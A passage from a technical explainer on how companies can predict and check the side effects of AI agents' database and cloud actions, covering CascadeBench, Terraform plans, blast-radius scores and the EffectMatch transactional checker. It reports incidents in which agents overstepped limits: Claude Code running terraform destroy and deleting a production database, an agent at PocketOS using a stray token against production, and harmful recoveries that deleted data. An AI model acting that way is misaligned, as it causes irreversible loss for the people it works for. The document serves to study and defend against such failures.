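For the first four models, looking up the rules closed about 70% of the gap between having no rules and having all the relevant ones. The last row shows a smaller open model that was fine-tuned (trained further) on the recorded changes. It scored best when given the rules but no better than the others without them, so it still needed the rules after training.

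Training also carried over poorly to new configurations. On new cases similar to the training data, a fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6% with the rules supplied. On CascadeBench it scored 41.3%, only about three points above the same model without fine-tuning.

In the abstract on the ICML conference's website, Nair and colleagues call looking up rules "a more robust foundation" than training. In the full paper, they make the weaker claim that the two complement each other. This fits the results better, since the highest score came from a trained model that also had the rules.

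The agent gained less on World of Workflows, which has thousands of rules. Opus 4.6's score rose from 40% to 45% for a single action and from 11% to 20% for a series of five actions. Gemini 3 Pro hardly improved on single actions.

Results for the three tiers look better, partly because the scoring differs. These are averages for the four commercial models:

| Cause of the change | No rules | Agent looks up rules | Relevant rules supplied |
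|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | 58% | 64% | 65% |
| Chain of rules | 1% | 64% | 66% |
| Conflicting rules | 0% | 51% | 58% |

The first two rows use the looser score, and all three leave out dates and internal IDs. On the looser score, the agent did almost as well on chains of rules as a model that had the rules from the start. On the strict score, it was 8 to 10 points behind. This suggests the agent often finds which fields will change but has more trouble predicting their new values. The tier results come from only 37 test cases.

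Nair and colleagues don't report how many tokens the agent uses, how long it takes or how much it costs to run. If it used its full allowance, it would send 15 requests before every write, which could noticeably increase the load on a busy platform. The agent also needs permission to read the rules, which companies often restrict. Without that permission, it does no better than a model that isn't given the rules.

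### What models miss when they have every rule

Nair and colleagues analysed two predictions by hand to see why models fail even when given all the relevant rules. In one, the action marked a supplier's invoice as fully matched to its order. Six rules then made 44 changes to invoices, orders, approvals and payments. The model predicted 22 changes, 15 of them correctly, so the overlap between predicted and actual changes was 29%.

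The model found 12 of the 16 changes made by the first two rules but only 3 of the 28 made by later ones. It missed a payment record that one of the later rules created, which would probably have been the most important effect for the company.

The model also left out many fields of newly created records. When a rule looped over several records, such as every line of an invoice, the model usually predicted a change to only one of them. Better lookups would not fix these errors, because the rules were already in the prompt. Newer models can probably trace longer chains than the models in this study could.

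Another option is to run the action in a copy of the system and read the audit log, which is how Nair and colleagues obtained the correct answers. This avoids errors in reasoning about the rules, but it requires an isolated copy with the same rules and similar data. ServiceNow's log also records only changes within ServiceNow, so if a rule notifies the billing software, any changes there will be missing from both the log and the benchmark's score.

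### Learning the rules from past changes

An agent that can't read the rules may be able to infer them from earlier changes. Zhang and Kasneci trained a small model to do this. Given examples of past actions and their effects in one database, the model predicts the effects of a new action there. They scored it with F1, which is twice the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predicted and actual changes.

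The model's F1 score was 0.016 without examples and 0.685 with 64. For a single prediction, the higher score corresponds to an overlap of about 52%. In a smaller comparison using the same kind of evidence, a general language model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.53, while the specialised model scored 0.68. All the tests used simulated databases whose rules stayed fixed. At a real company, examples from before a rule change could lead to wrong predictions.

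### Inventories and traffic records

Many companies already keep a configuration management database, which lists their servers, applications and devices and the dependencies between them. These lists are often out of date. One participant in *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) said that theirs was at best a server list, possibly outdated, that didn't show how the servers were connected. An audit by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog (DOJ OIG) found incomplete and outdated records of the department's systems, although most of the errors were minor.

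An accurate inventory can still be too coarse if it shows ServiceNow as a single item and leaves out the thousands of rules inside it. Searching application code can also miss dependencies. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026) describes an update to an operating-system image that cut running services off from the network, although nothing in the services' code mentioned the image.

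Companies can also draw a map from traffic. In distributed tracing, each request carries an ID that services pass along, which shows where the request went. But the ID can get lost when a service puts work in a queue. The trace then breaks: the task still runs, but the next call looks as if no request had caused it. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 673 of 1,133 services on a large video platform had at least one such break in July 2025.

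Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls without a visible cause and found that 53% were not breaks, because they were independent of any user request or deliberately separate from it. Their repair system, which uses an AI agent, cut the share of calls with a break from 20.1% to 8.6% in 112 days.

Tracing also requires services to produce traces, which older or third-party software often doesn't do, according to *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025). An operating system can record connections without these traces. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a test of this approach that found 32 connections among 20 services in three minutes. The test used artificial, steady traffic, so it doesn't show whether the approach finds connections that services rarely use.

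A map of connections built from recorded traffic leaves out paths that nothing has used yet. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) reports that the number of connections found in one demonstration system varied between 22 and 30 across runs. At PocketOS, such a map would probably have lacked the route from a staging task to the production volume until the agent used it.

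### Plans that list changes in advance

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud resources according to code. Its `plan` command compares the code with the existing resources and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. The list is more specific than a general dependency map because it covers one proposed change. But HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the real effect can differ if something else changes the system first. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* adds that a plan can also list unnecessary updates.

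Terraform tracks the resources it manages in a state file, and errors in that file can make its plans badly wrong. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) explains how this led to the DataTalks.Club deletion in February 2026. He had moved to a new computer without copying the state file. When Claude Code ran Terraform to deploy a different website, the plan listed many resources to create, because Terraform had no record of the existing ones. Grigorev noticed the long list and stopped the agent, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

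He then copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could tell the duplicates from the originals. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It ran `terraform destroy` to remove the duplicates, and Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and servers.

Terraform can list the resources it will destroy before it acts, so a careful review of that list would probably have prevented the loss. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps the state file in shared storage.

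Even a correct state file covers only what Terraform manages. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) points out that changes made outside the code break the assumption that Terraform manages everything, and emergency repairs are often made by hand. A Terraform plan also lists changes to resources but doesn't predict how other software will respond. It would show that a message queue will be deleted, but not that invoices will stop going out as a result.

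### Graphs of permissions and tools

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security in agent interactions, describes research that defines the blast radius as every resource an account can access in a graph of permissions. Such a graph helps identify excessive access, but it can miss tokens that nobody knows about. It also leaves out the effects of a permitted write, which might trigger a business rule that changes a table the agent can't edit.

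People can gain access through agents too. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance specialist in healthcare describes a user with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't allowed to see them. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent. A graph of only each person's own permissions would not show this.

*X-AgentRed* (2026) draws a graph of an agent's tools instead. It links two tools if one can provide something the other needs, such as a file to send. The graph shows how harmless-looking tools can combine, but a link doesn't mean the second tool will run, since it may need other inputs or permissions. Whether a sequence is harmful can also depend on which file is involved.

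### Estimating the blast radius of one action

Some researchers try to put a number on an action's possible effects before an agent carries it out. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present a system for agents that repair failing services. It simulates each proposed repair and calculates

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

over all services *s* within three connections of the target. The weight *w* reflects how much traffic a service handles, and *p* is the share of the simulated time for which action *a* slows it down or causes errors. If a restart disturbs a busy login service with weight 0.8 for 10% of the time and a reporting service with weight 0.2 for 50%, *B* is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18.

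In tests with deliberately introduced faults, an agent harmed 25.6% of the healthy services when it acted directly. Limiting the agent to five types of action reduced this to 14.2%. The full system reduced it to 5.2% and sent 35% of actions to a person for approval.

The calculation assumes a complete map, so a service missing from the map adds nothing to *B*. The approval rule compares each action's *B* with the largest *B* among the repairs proposed for the same incident, so if all the proposals are dangerous, the least dangerous one can still pass without review.

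*Bounded Agents* (2026) limits in advance the damage an agent could spread. Each resource has a value for the damage it could spread, and an agent may use a resource only if it is within the agent's scope and its value fits the agent's remaining budget. An agent that delegates work can't pass on more than it has, so a hijacked helper stays within the original limit. But a resource with an unnoticed connection will probably get a value that is too low.

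*Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to predict which other programs a code change will break. In its simulated systems, a dependency graph scored an F1 of 0.431, compared with 0.571 for a language model trained on the results of earlier changes. The graph was better at predicting failures along known connections, and the trained model was better at predicting the rest. About 35% of the programs that broke did so through connections the graph did not contain.

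With only ownership links, the graph found 17% of the failures. Adding software packages, API calls, data and deployment settings raised that to 69%. The ownership-only graph had no false alarms, but about a fifth of the programs on the fullest graph's list did not break.

### How far a half-right map can be relied on

If a prediction lists as many changes as actually occur, an overlap of *J* means that it found a share of

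2*J* ÷ (1 + *J*)

of the real changes. The discovery agent's best overall strict score on CascadeBench, 32%, corresponds to about 48% of the changes, and its best on World of Workflows, 45%, to about 62%. Its map is therefore roughly half right.

A map like this is better for stopping actions than for approving them. If it predicts a payment that nobody requested, a person should check before the agent continues, even though the prediction may be wrong. But the map may also miss harmful changes, so an action isn't necessarily safe when no harm is predicted. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions have a harmful side effect, and the map reveals half of these with no false alarms. After the company blocks them, about 2.6% of the remaining actions (2.5 ÷ 97.5) are still harmful. This share could be higher if the worst effects come late in a chain, as the payment record did.

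Checking directly is often better than predicting when it takes few resources. Su and colleagues compared the two approaches on 40 tasks, with a score that starts at 1 and drops by 0.25 for each broken service and 0.05 for each preventive fix or release. Acting on the dependency graph scored 0.685, and acting on the trained model's predictions scored 0.757. Testing every dependent service first scored 0.826 with a deduction of 0.01 per test, and 0.780 with a deduction of 0.02. If the score kept falling at that rate, relying on predictions alone would score higher once the deduction per test exceeded about 0.025, a tenth of the deduction for a broken service.

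*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents were reluctant to use a prediction tool even when it would have helped, and that some misinterpreted its results. A company could avoid the first problem by having its own software run the prediction before every important write.

If nobody can undo an action or test it in a copy of the system, a half-right prediction of its side effects doesn't justify letting the agent act alone. Permissions that block the action are safer because they don't depend on predicting its effects. They also have to cover any token the agent might find, as happened at PocketOS.

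## EffectMatch: comparing what changed with what was approved

Predicting side effects is unreliable, and permissions only limit what an agent may attempt. Databases allow another kind of control because they can make a change provisionally and let software inspect the result before it becomes permanent. In September 2026, researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology in China presented EffectMatch, a program that uses this ability to check agents' work. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the program using an invoice as an example.

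An agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid, and the company's application has approved that change. The agent sends the command, the database returns a success message, and the next step of the workflow begins. But a database trigger has also written a notification that nobody approved, and the success message doesn't include it. Agents in World of Workflows got similarly incomplete replies.

The company might also put the vendor on a blocklist after the approval, which makes the approval out of date. Or the agent might send a payment to an outside service and never receive the reply.

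### From approval to commit

EffectMatch relies on transactions, which are groups of database changes that either all take effect or don't take effect at all. A commit makes the changes permanent, and a rollback discards them.

The application first specifies which changes it permits. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If the vendor goes on the blocklist, the approval lapses because the state has changed. A retry can't reuse the approval either, even after a crash.

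EffectMatch then looks for every way the command could cause a lasting change, such as through triggers, stored functions, links to other databases and network access. It has to watch or block each one. If it can't classify one, it doesn't run the command.

Next, the command runs inside a private transaction that stays open. EffectMatch records every write to the tables it covers, whether the command or a trigger caused it. Some triggers normally wait until the commit, so EffectMatch makes them run early. It then compares the recorded changes with the approved ones. In the example, it finds one more write than was approved and rolls back both writes, so the invoice is still pending and no notification exists.

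If the changes match, EffectMatch checks that the database's configuration is still the same and commits the transaction it inspected. In both cases it saves the decision. Later steps that depend on the invoice, such as reconciling the accounts, must read that record and can run only if it shows an exact result. This requirement applies even if the original process has crashed.

### The three verdicts

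Let *A* be the approved changes and *E* the changes that actually happened. Both are lists in which repetitions count. In the example,

*A* = { invoice 4711: pending → paid }

*E* = { invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification about invoice 4711 }

| Verdict | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | *E* is complete and equals *A* | Dependent steps may run once the change is final |
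| Diverged | *E* is complete but differs from *A* | EffectMatch rolls the change back if it can, and dependent steps stop |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that *E* is complete | Dependent steps stop |

Completeness is the hardest condition to meet, because a long list of recorded changes is not evidence that every change was recorded. EffectMatch therefore checks the routes before it runs the command.

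The verdict also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Counting the writes to each table is enough to expose the notification. But it can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one customer's name, so the main database tests compared values as well.

### Tests with deliberate faults

Zhang and colleagues wrote approvals by hand for 12 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, using the customer's request, the starting data and the business rules. In one task, a customer wants to cancel whatever part of an order can still be cancelled. A phone in the order has arrived, but its case hasn't shipped. The approval allows four changes: a new status for the order, a new status for the case, a refund of 35 and the method of repayment. When the researchers raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result.

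They introduced four faults into each task: leaving out a write, repeating one, altering a value and changing an unrelated field. In 9 of the 48 combinations of task and fault, the repeated write left the result correct. The other 39 produced wrong results, and the researchers ran each three times. They compared EffectMatch with saving every result and with discarding a result whenever a tool reported an error:

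| Test | Save everything | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, no fault: correct results out of 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 12 tasks, with faults: wrong results saved out of 117 | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 tasks, no fault: correct results out of 618 | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| 206 tasks, write left out: wrong results saved in 618 runs | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| 206 tasks, write repeated: wrong results saved in 618 runs | 138 | 138 | 0 |

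Discarding results after errors didn't help with the 12 tasks, because wrong results often come with a success response. It also meant losing some correct results after harmless errors.

The 206-task test is less demanding than its size suggests because its approved results were saved from earlier clean runs of the same recorded tool calls. A clean repeat was therefore almost certain to match. The test shows that EffectMatch can enforce an approved result it is given, but not that anyone could specify those results in advance for all 206 tasks.

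On three database tasks, the researchers also tested AgentSpec, an existing tool that checks an agent's commands against rules. It caught extra writes that were visible in the command but missed all 27 cases in which a trigger changed the result, all of which EffectMatch caught. A simpler comparison workflow that used the database's ordinary audit records also rejected a hidden write, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a check inside the transaction would work if it had the same target and a full view of the changes.

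EffectMatch's more distinctive feature is that it ties the approval, the inspected changes and the later steps to one another. The researchers tested this by removing one part at a time, in 20 runs each. The full system stopped the fault in every run, and the reduced one let it through in every run:

| Part removed | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Complete record of changes | An additional write became permanent |
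| Check of who approved | An approval from the wrong source counted |
| Single use of an approval | A repeated request had a second effect outside |
| Saved decision | A dependent step ran after a known mismatch |
| Link to the inspected result | A permit for a "paid" invoice committed a "cancelled" one |
| Final configuration check | A change went through after database permissions had changed |

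The researchers built each fault to exploit the missing part, so the results show that each part does a separate job, but not how often a company would need it.

Another 80 cases tested plans with several steps in a line, in branches, or in a mix of both. Disruptions included failures partway through, changed plans and stale approvals. EffectMatch kept the completed steps, stopped those that depended on a failed step, and gave the next worker a status report that matched the saved data in all 80 cases.

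The tests with live agents provide less evidence about safety, because every run produced a correct result and EffectMatch had no errors to catch. Three set-ups, one of them OpenAI's Codex, ran six tasks for a total of 108 runs. In three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, the agent didn't call the finishing tool, so its correct work wasn't saved. The researchers made the software finish automatically and reran those three successfully.

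EffectMatch added about one millisecond to a typical simulated task. In a PostgreSQL test, checking the routes raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Both delays are negligible next to the time a language model takes to answer. Locking could cause longer delays, because EffectMatch locks every covered table from before the command until the commit or rollback. The database tests ran fixed commands, which finish quickly. If an agent waited for a language model's answer with the transaction open, other users could wait much longer.

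### When the reply never comes

A company can't roll back a payment it has already sent to an outside service. If EffectMatch controls the only credential for the service, it can build the request itself from the approval, so the agent can't add anything. It then reads back whatever evidence the service offers. If the reply is lost and the evidence doesn't show what happened, EffectMatch gives a verdict of indeterminate, doesn't resend the payment, and blocks the steps that depend on it.

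Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe three risky alternatives to waiting. The agent can pay again and perhaps pay twice, assume the payment succeeded and perhaps leave the bill unpaid, or request a refund for a payment that may never have happened. Waiting avoids these errors but doesn't establish whether the payment went through. They argue that software on the agent's side can't solve this in general unless the service provider offers a reliable way to find out what happened or to repeat the request safely.

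One such way is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with a request and the service stores. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. This prevents duplicates only if the service supports keys and still has this one stored.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much keys help by interrupting agents' actions in a simulated system. In 200 runs with a crash or a repeated request, simple set-ups duplicated the action 117 times, while the full system, which used keys, never did. But when Xu switched off the step that checks the target for the outcome, all 100 actions that had succeeded just before a crash were left with an unknown outcome, though none was duplicated. The agent's side needs to know the outcome before it can continue. The full system handled only about a seventh as many actions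 per second as the simplest set-up.

Querying the service doesn't always show whether a retry is safe. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a query can find no payment while the original request is still on its way. A retry is then unsafe unless the service would recognise it as a duplicate, which it won't once the idempotency key has expired. In their 37 simulated cases, the four best methods could each confirm safe completion in only 28.

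Agents also do harm when no reply is lost. An agent may write a program to make several changes, and the program may fail after the first two. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines what agents did after such failures in recorded runs on a test platform with simulated apps. It estimates that 24.6% of these recoveries did harm (95% interval: 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in its sample duplicated something. The others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the sample came from a shopping app and a few models, so the rate may not apply to other work.

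Letting the model choose its own idempotency keys didn't noticeably help in a small trial of 17 cases, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its code. Keys that software derived from the content of the request would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. But they would also have matched writes that the task required in 30 cases, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied. A better key would identify the step in the task, and software outside the model should assign it.

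### Sagas and a flight that nobody can refund

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for long jobs that can't stay inside one transaction. A saga splits the job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which commits separately. Each step has a compensation, *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ, a later action that reverses its business effect. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

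*C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that has €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600. The hotel cancellation also succeeds, but the flight is non-refundable, so the company has paid €900 for a trip it has called off.

A different order would have avoided the loss:

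| Step | Compensation | Loss if the agent stops after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel, €700 | Cancel it | None |
| Look up the price of the flight, €900 | None needed | None |
| Compare the total with the budget | None needed | None |
| Book the flight | None exists | €900 |

The agent would stop at the third step and cancel the hotel. In general, an agent should do the reversible steps first, check everything it can, and leave the irreversible step until last.

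This doesn't work if two steps are irreversible. Suppose the traveller also needs a non-refundable €100 conference ticket, and there is a 20% chance that tickets have sold out and a 2% chance that the flight booking fails. If the agent books the flight first, the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.20 × €900, or about €176. If it buys the ticket first, the expected loss is 0.80 × 0.02 × €100, or €1.60. Buying the ticket first makes the expected loss much smaller, but neither order removes the risk.

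Compensation has other weaknesses. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) notes that other systems can see the original change until the compensation runs. A supplier might read an offer and start work before the company withdraws it. A compensation is also a new write, so it can trigger business rules of its own, and its reply can get lost. EffectMatch therefore requires a separate approval for it.

### Other transactional systems for agents

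*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. Its system records each step with its dependencies and compensation, and uses separate agents to check the work. The paper illustrates the system with travel bookings, but its experiments used planning problems, such as coordinating a family's arrivals for Thanksgiving dinner, rather than live booking services. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensation, since the model can get it wrong.

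*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead holds back actions that can't be reversed. In one example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The reservations go through immediately because Atomix can cancel them. The email waits until the whole booking is ready, and if a reservation fails, Atomix discards the email. In 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, a saga sent 400 emails and Atomix sent none. Both still delivered all 500 valid emails.

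That result depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 went out. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together, because the second can fail after the first has gone through. It records what went through so a person can deal with the rest.

Cordon works similarly. It makes local changes in a separate copy and keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. This lets it catch problems that no single step reveals, such as a secret that passes from a log into a summary and then into a chat message. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Cordon* that the system stopped all 45 risky workflows in their tests, whereas methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only record the message and help compensate for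 its effects. A more recent system, *Agentic Transaction* (2026), applies the same approach to agents that analyse data, and commits their work only if it meets the task's conditions.

Atomix and Cordon mainly control when an action may take effect, while EffectMatch checks whether the action's result matches what was approved. Atomix relies on the effects declared in its tool descriptions, so it would probably miss an undeclared notification from a trigger. A company could combine Atomix with EffectMatch, since Atomix allows a custom check before each commit.

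Such systems are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, classified 435 works and found that only 27 included a way to roll anything back.

### Who writes the list of permitted changes

EffectMatch requires someone to list the approved changes before the agent acts. In the invoice example, the company might want a notification whenever an invoice is paid. If the list leaves out that notification, EffectMatch will reject correct work. On a platform like ServiceNow, where one update can set off dozens of others, the list could be very long. Leaving routine tables out of the comparison would shorten the list but hide any harmful changes in those tables.

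Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a language model could write the approvals. The discovery agent in CascadeBench found only about half of an action's effects, which suggests that a model's approvals would often be incomplete. The agent doing the work shouldn't write its own approvals anyway, because it would be checking itself.

Copying the result of an earlier run, as in the 206-task test, takes less work but can approve the wrong thing. If the trigger had already existed during that run, the notification would be part of the approved result.

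Even people may struggle to say what they want. In one of the public database tasks, the detailed instructions lead to nine employees but the last sentence gives the number as ten, so the researchers had to choose. They picked the 12 business tasks partly because the requests were clear enough to settle in advance. They wrote approvals for three of the 21 database tasks in the collection they used. Many of the others needed further set-up or business rules, and some required the agent to create new triggers or permissions.

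These difficulties matter less for routine work. A company can write one rule for cancelling unshipped items and apply it to every order. If an approval is incomplete, EffectMatch rejects the change and shows what was missing, so a person can decide whether to permit it. That makes the method practical for operations a company repeats often, such as refunds or payroll. It is poorly suited to open-ended repairs, because nobody knows the right changes until someone has found the fault. The destructive decisions at PocketOS and, reportedly, at AWS came during repairs.

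Reviewing each action beforehand is no substitute for checking what it changed. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the information available before each action in 38 pairs. One action in each pair had a hidden effect, but the information was identical for both, so no reviewer could have told them apart without seeing the results. The model approved eight pairs and withheld approval from 30, so it would have let through eight hidden effects and stopped 30 harmless actions.

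### What SaaS products offer outsiders

A company can hold a transaction open in its own database, but it usually can't do that in a vendor's. Trofimov and Novikov looked for signs of better support in 98,291 tools on public MCP servers in July 2026. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world. They found that 74% of the tools had at least one of these labels, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools. Excluding that publisher's tools, the share was 53%.

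Even a full set of labels would not be enough, because none of them provides an idempotency key, a way to look up what happened, or a compensating action. Some services probably offer these features anyway, since the researchers counted only what the servers declared. But a programmer has to learn each tool separately, and an agent can't rely on finding the features.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) proposes that services make writes tentative until the caller confirms them. The airline and the conference would each hold a place for a limited time. The agent would confirm only after getting both holds, and otherwise they would expire. The paper also proposes that services accept one identifier for a whole task and reverse everything done under it. Vendors would have to build both features and decide how long to hold a room or a seat for an agent that might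 never confirm.

Without such features, EffectMatch can only detect a problem in a SaaS product after the change. In a test with GitHub issues, it read five fields back after each edit. If the title didn't match, it stopped the next step, but the wrong title remained on GitHub. It would also have missed a change to anything outside those five fields.

These systems also protect only the actions that go through them, so they wouldn't stop an agent that used a stray token, as happened at PocketOS. A soft delete built into the vendor's API would still apply.
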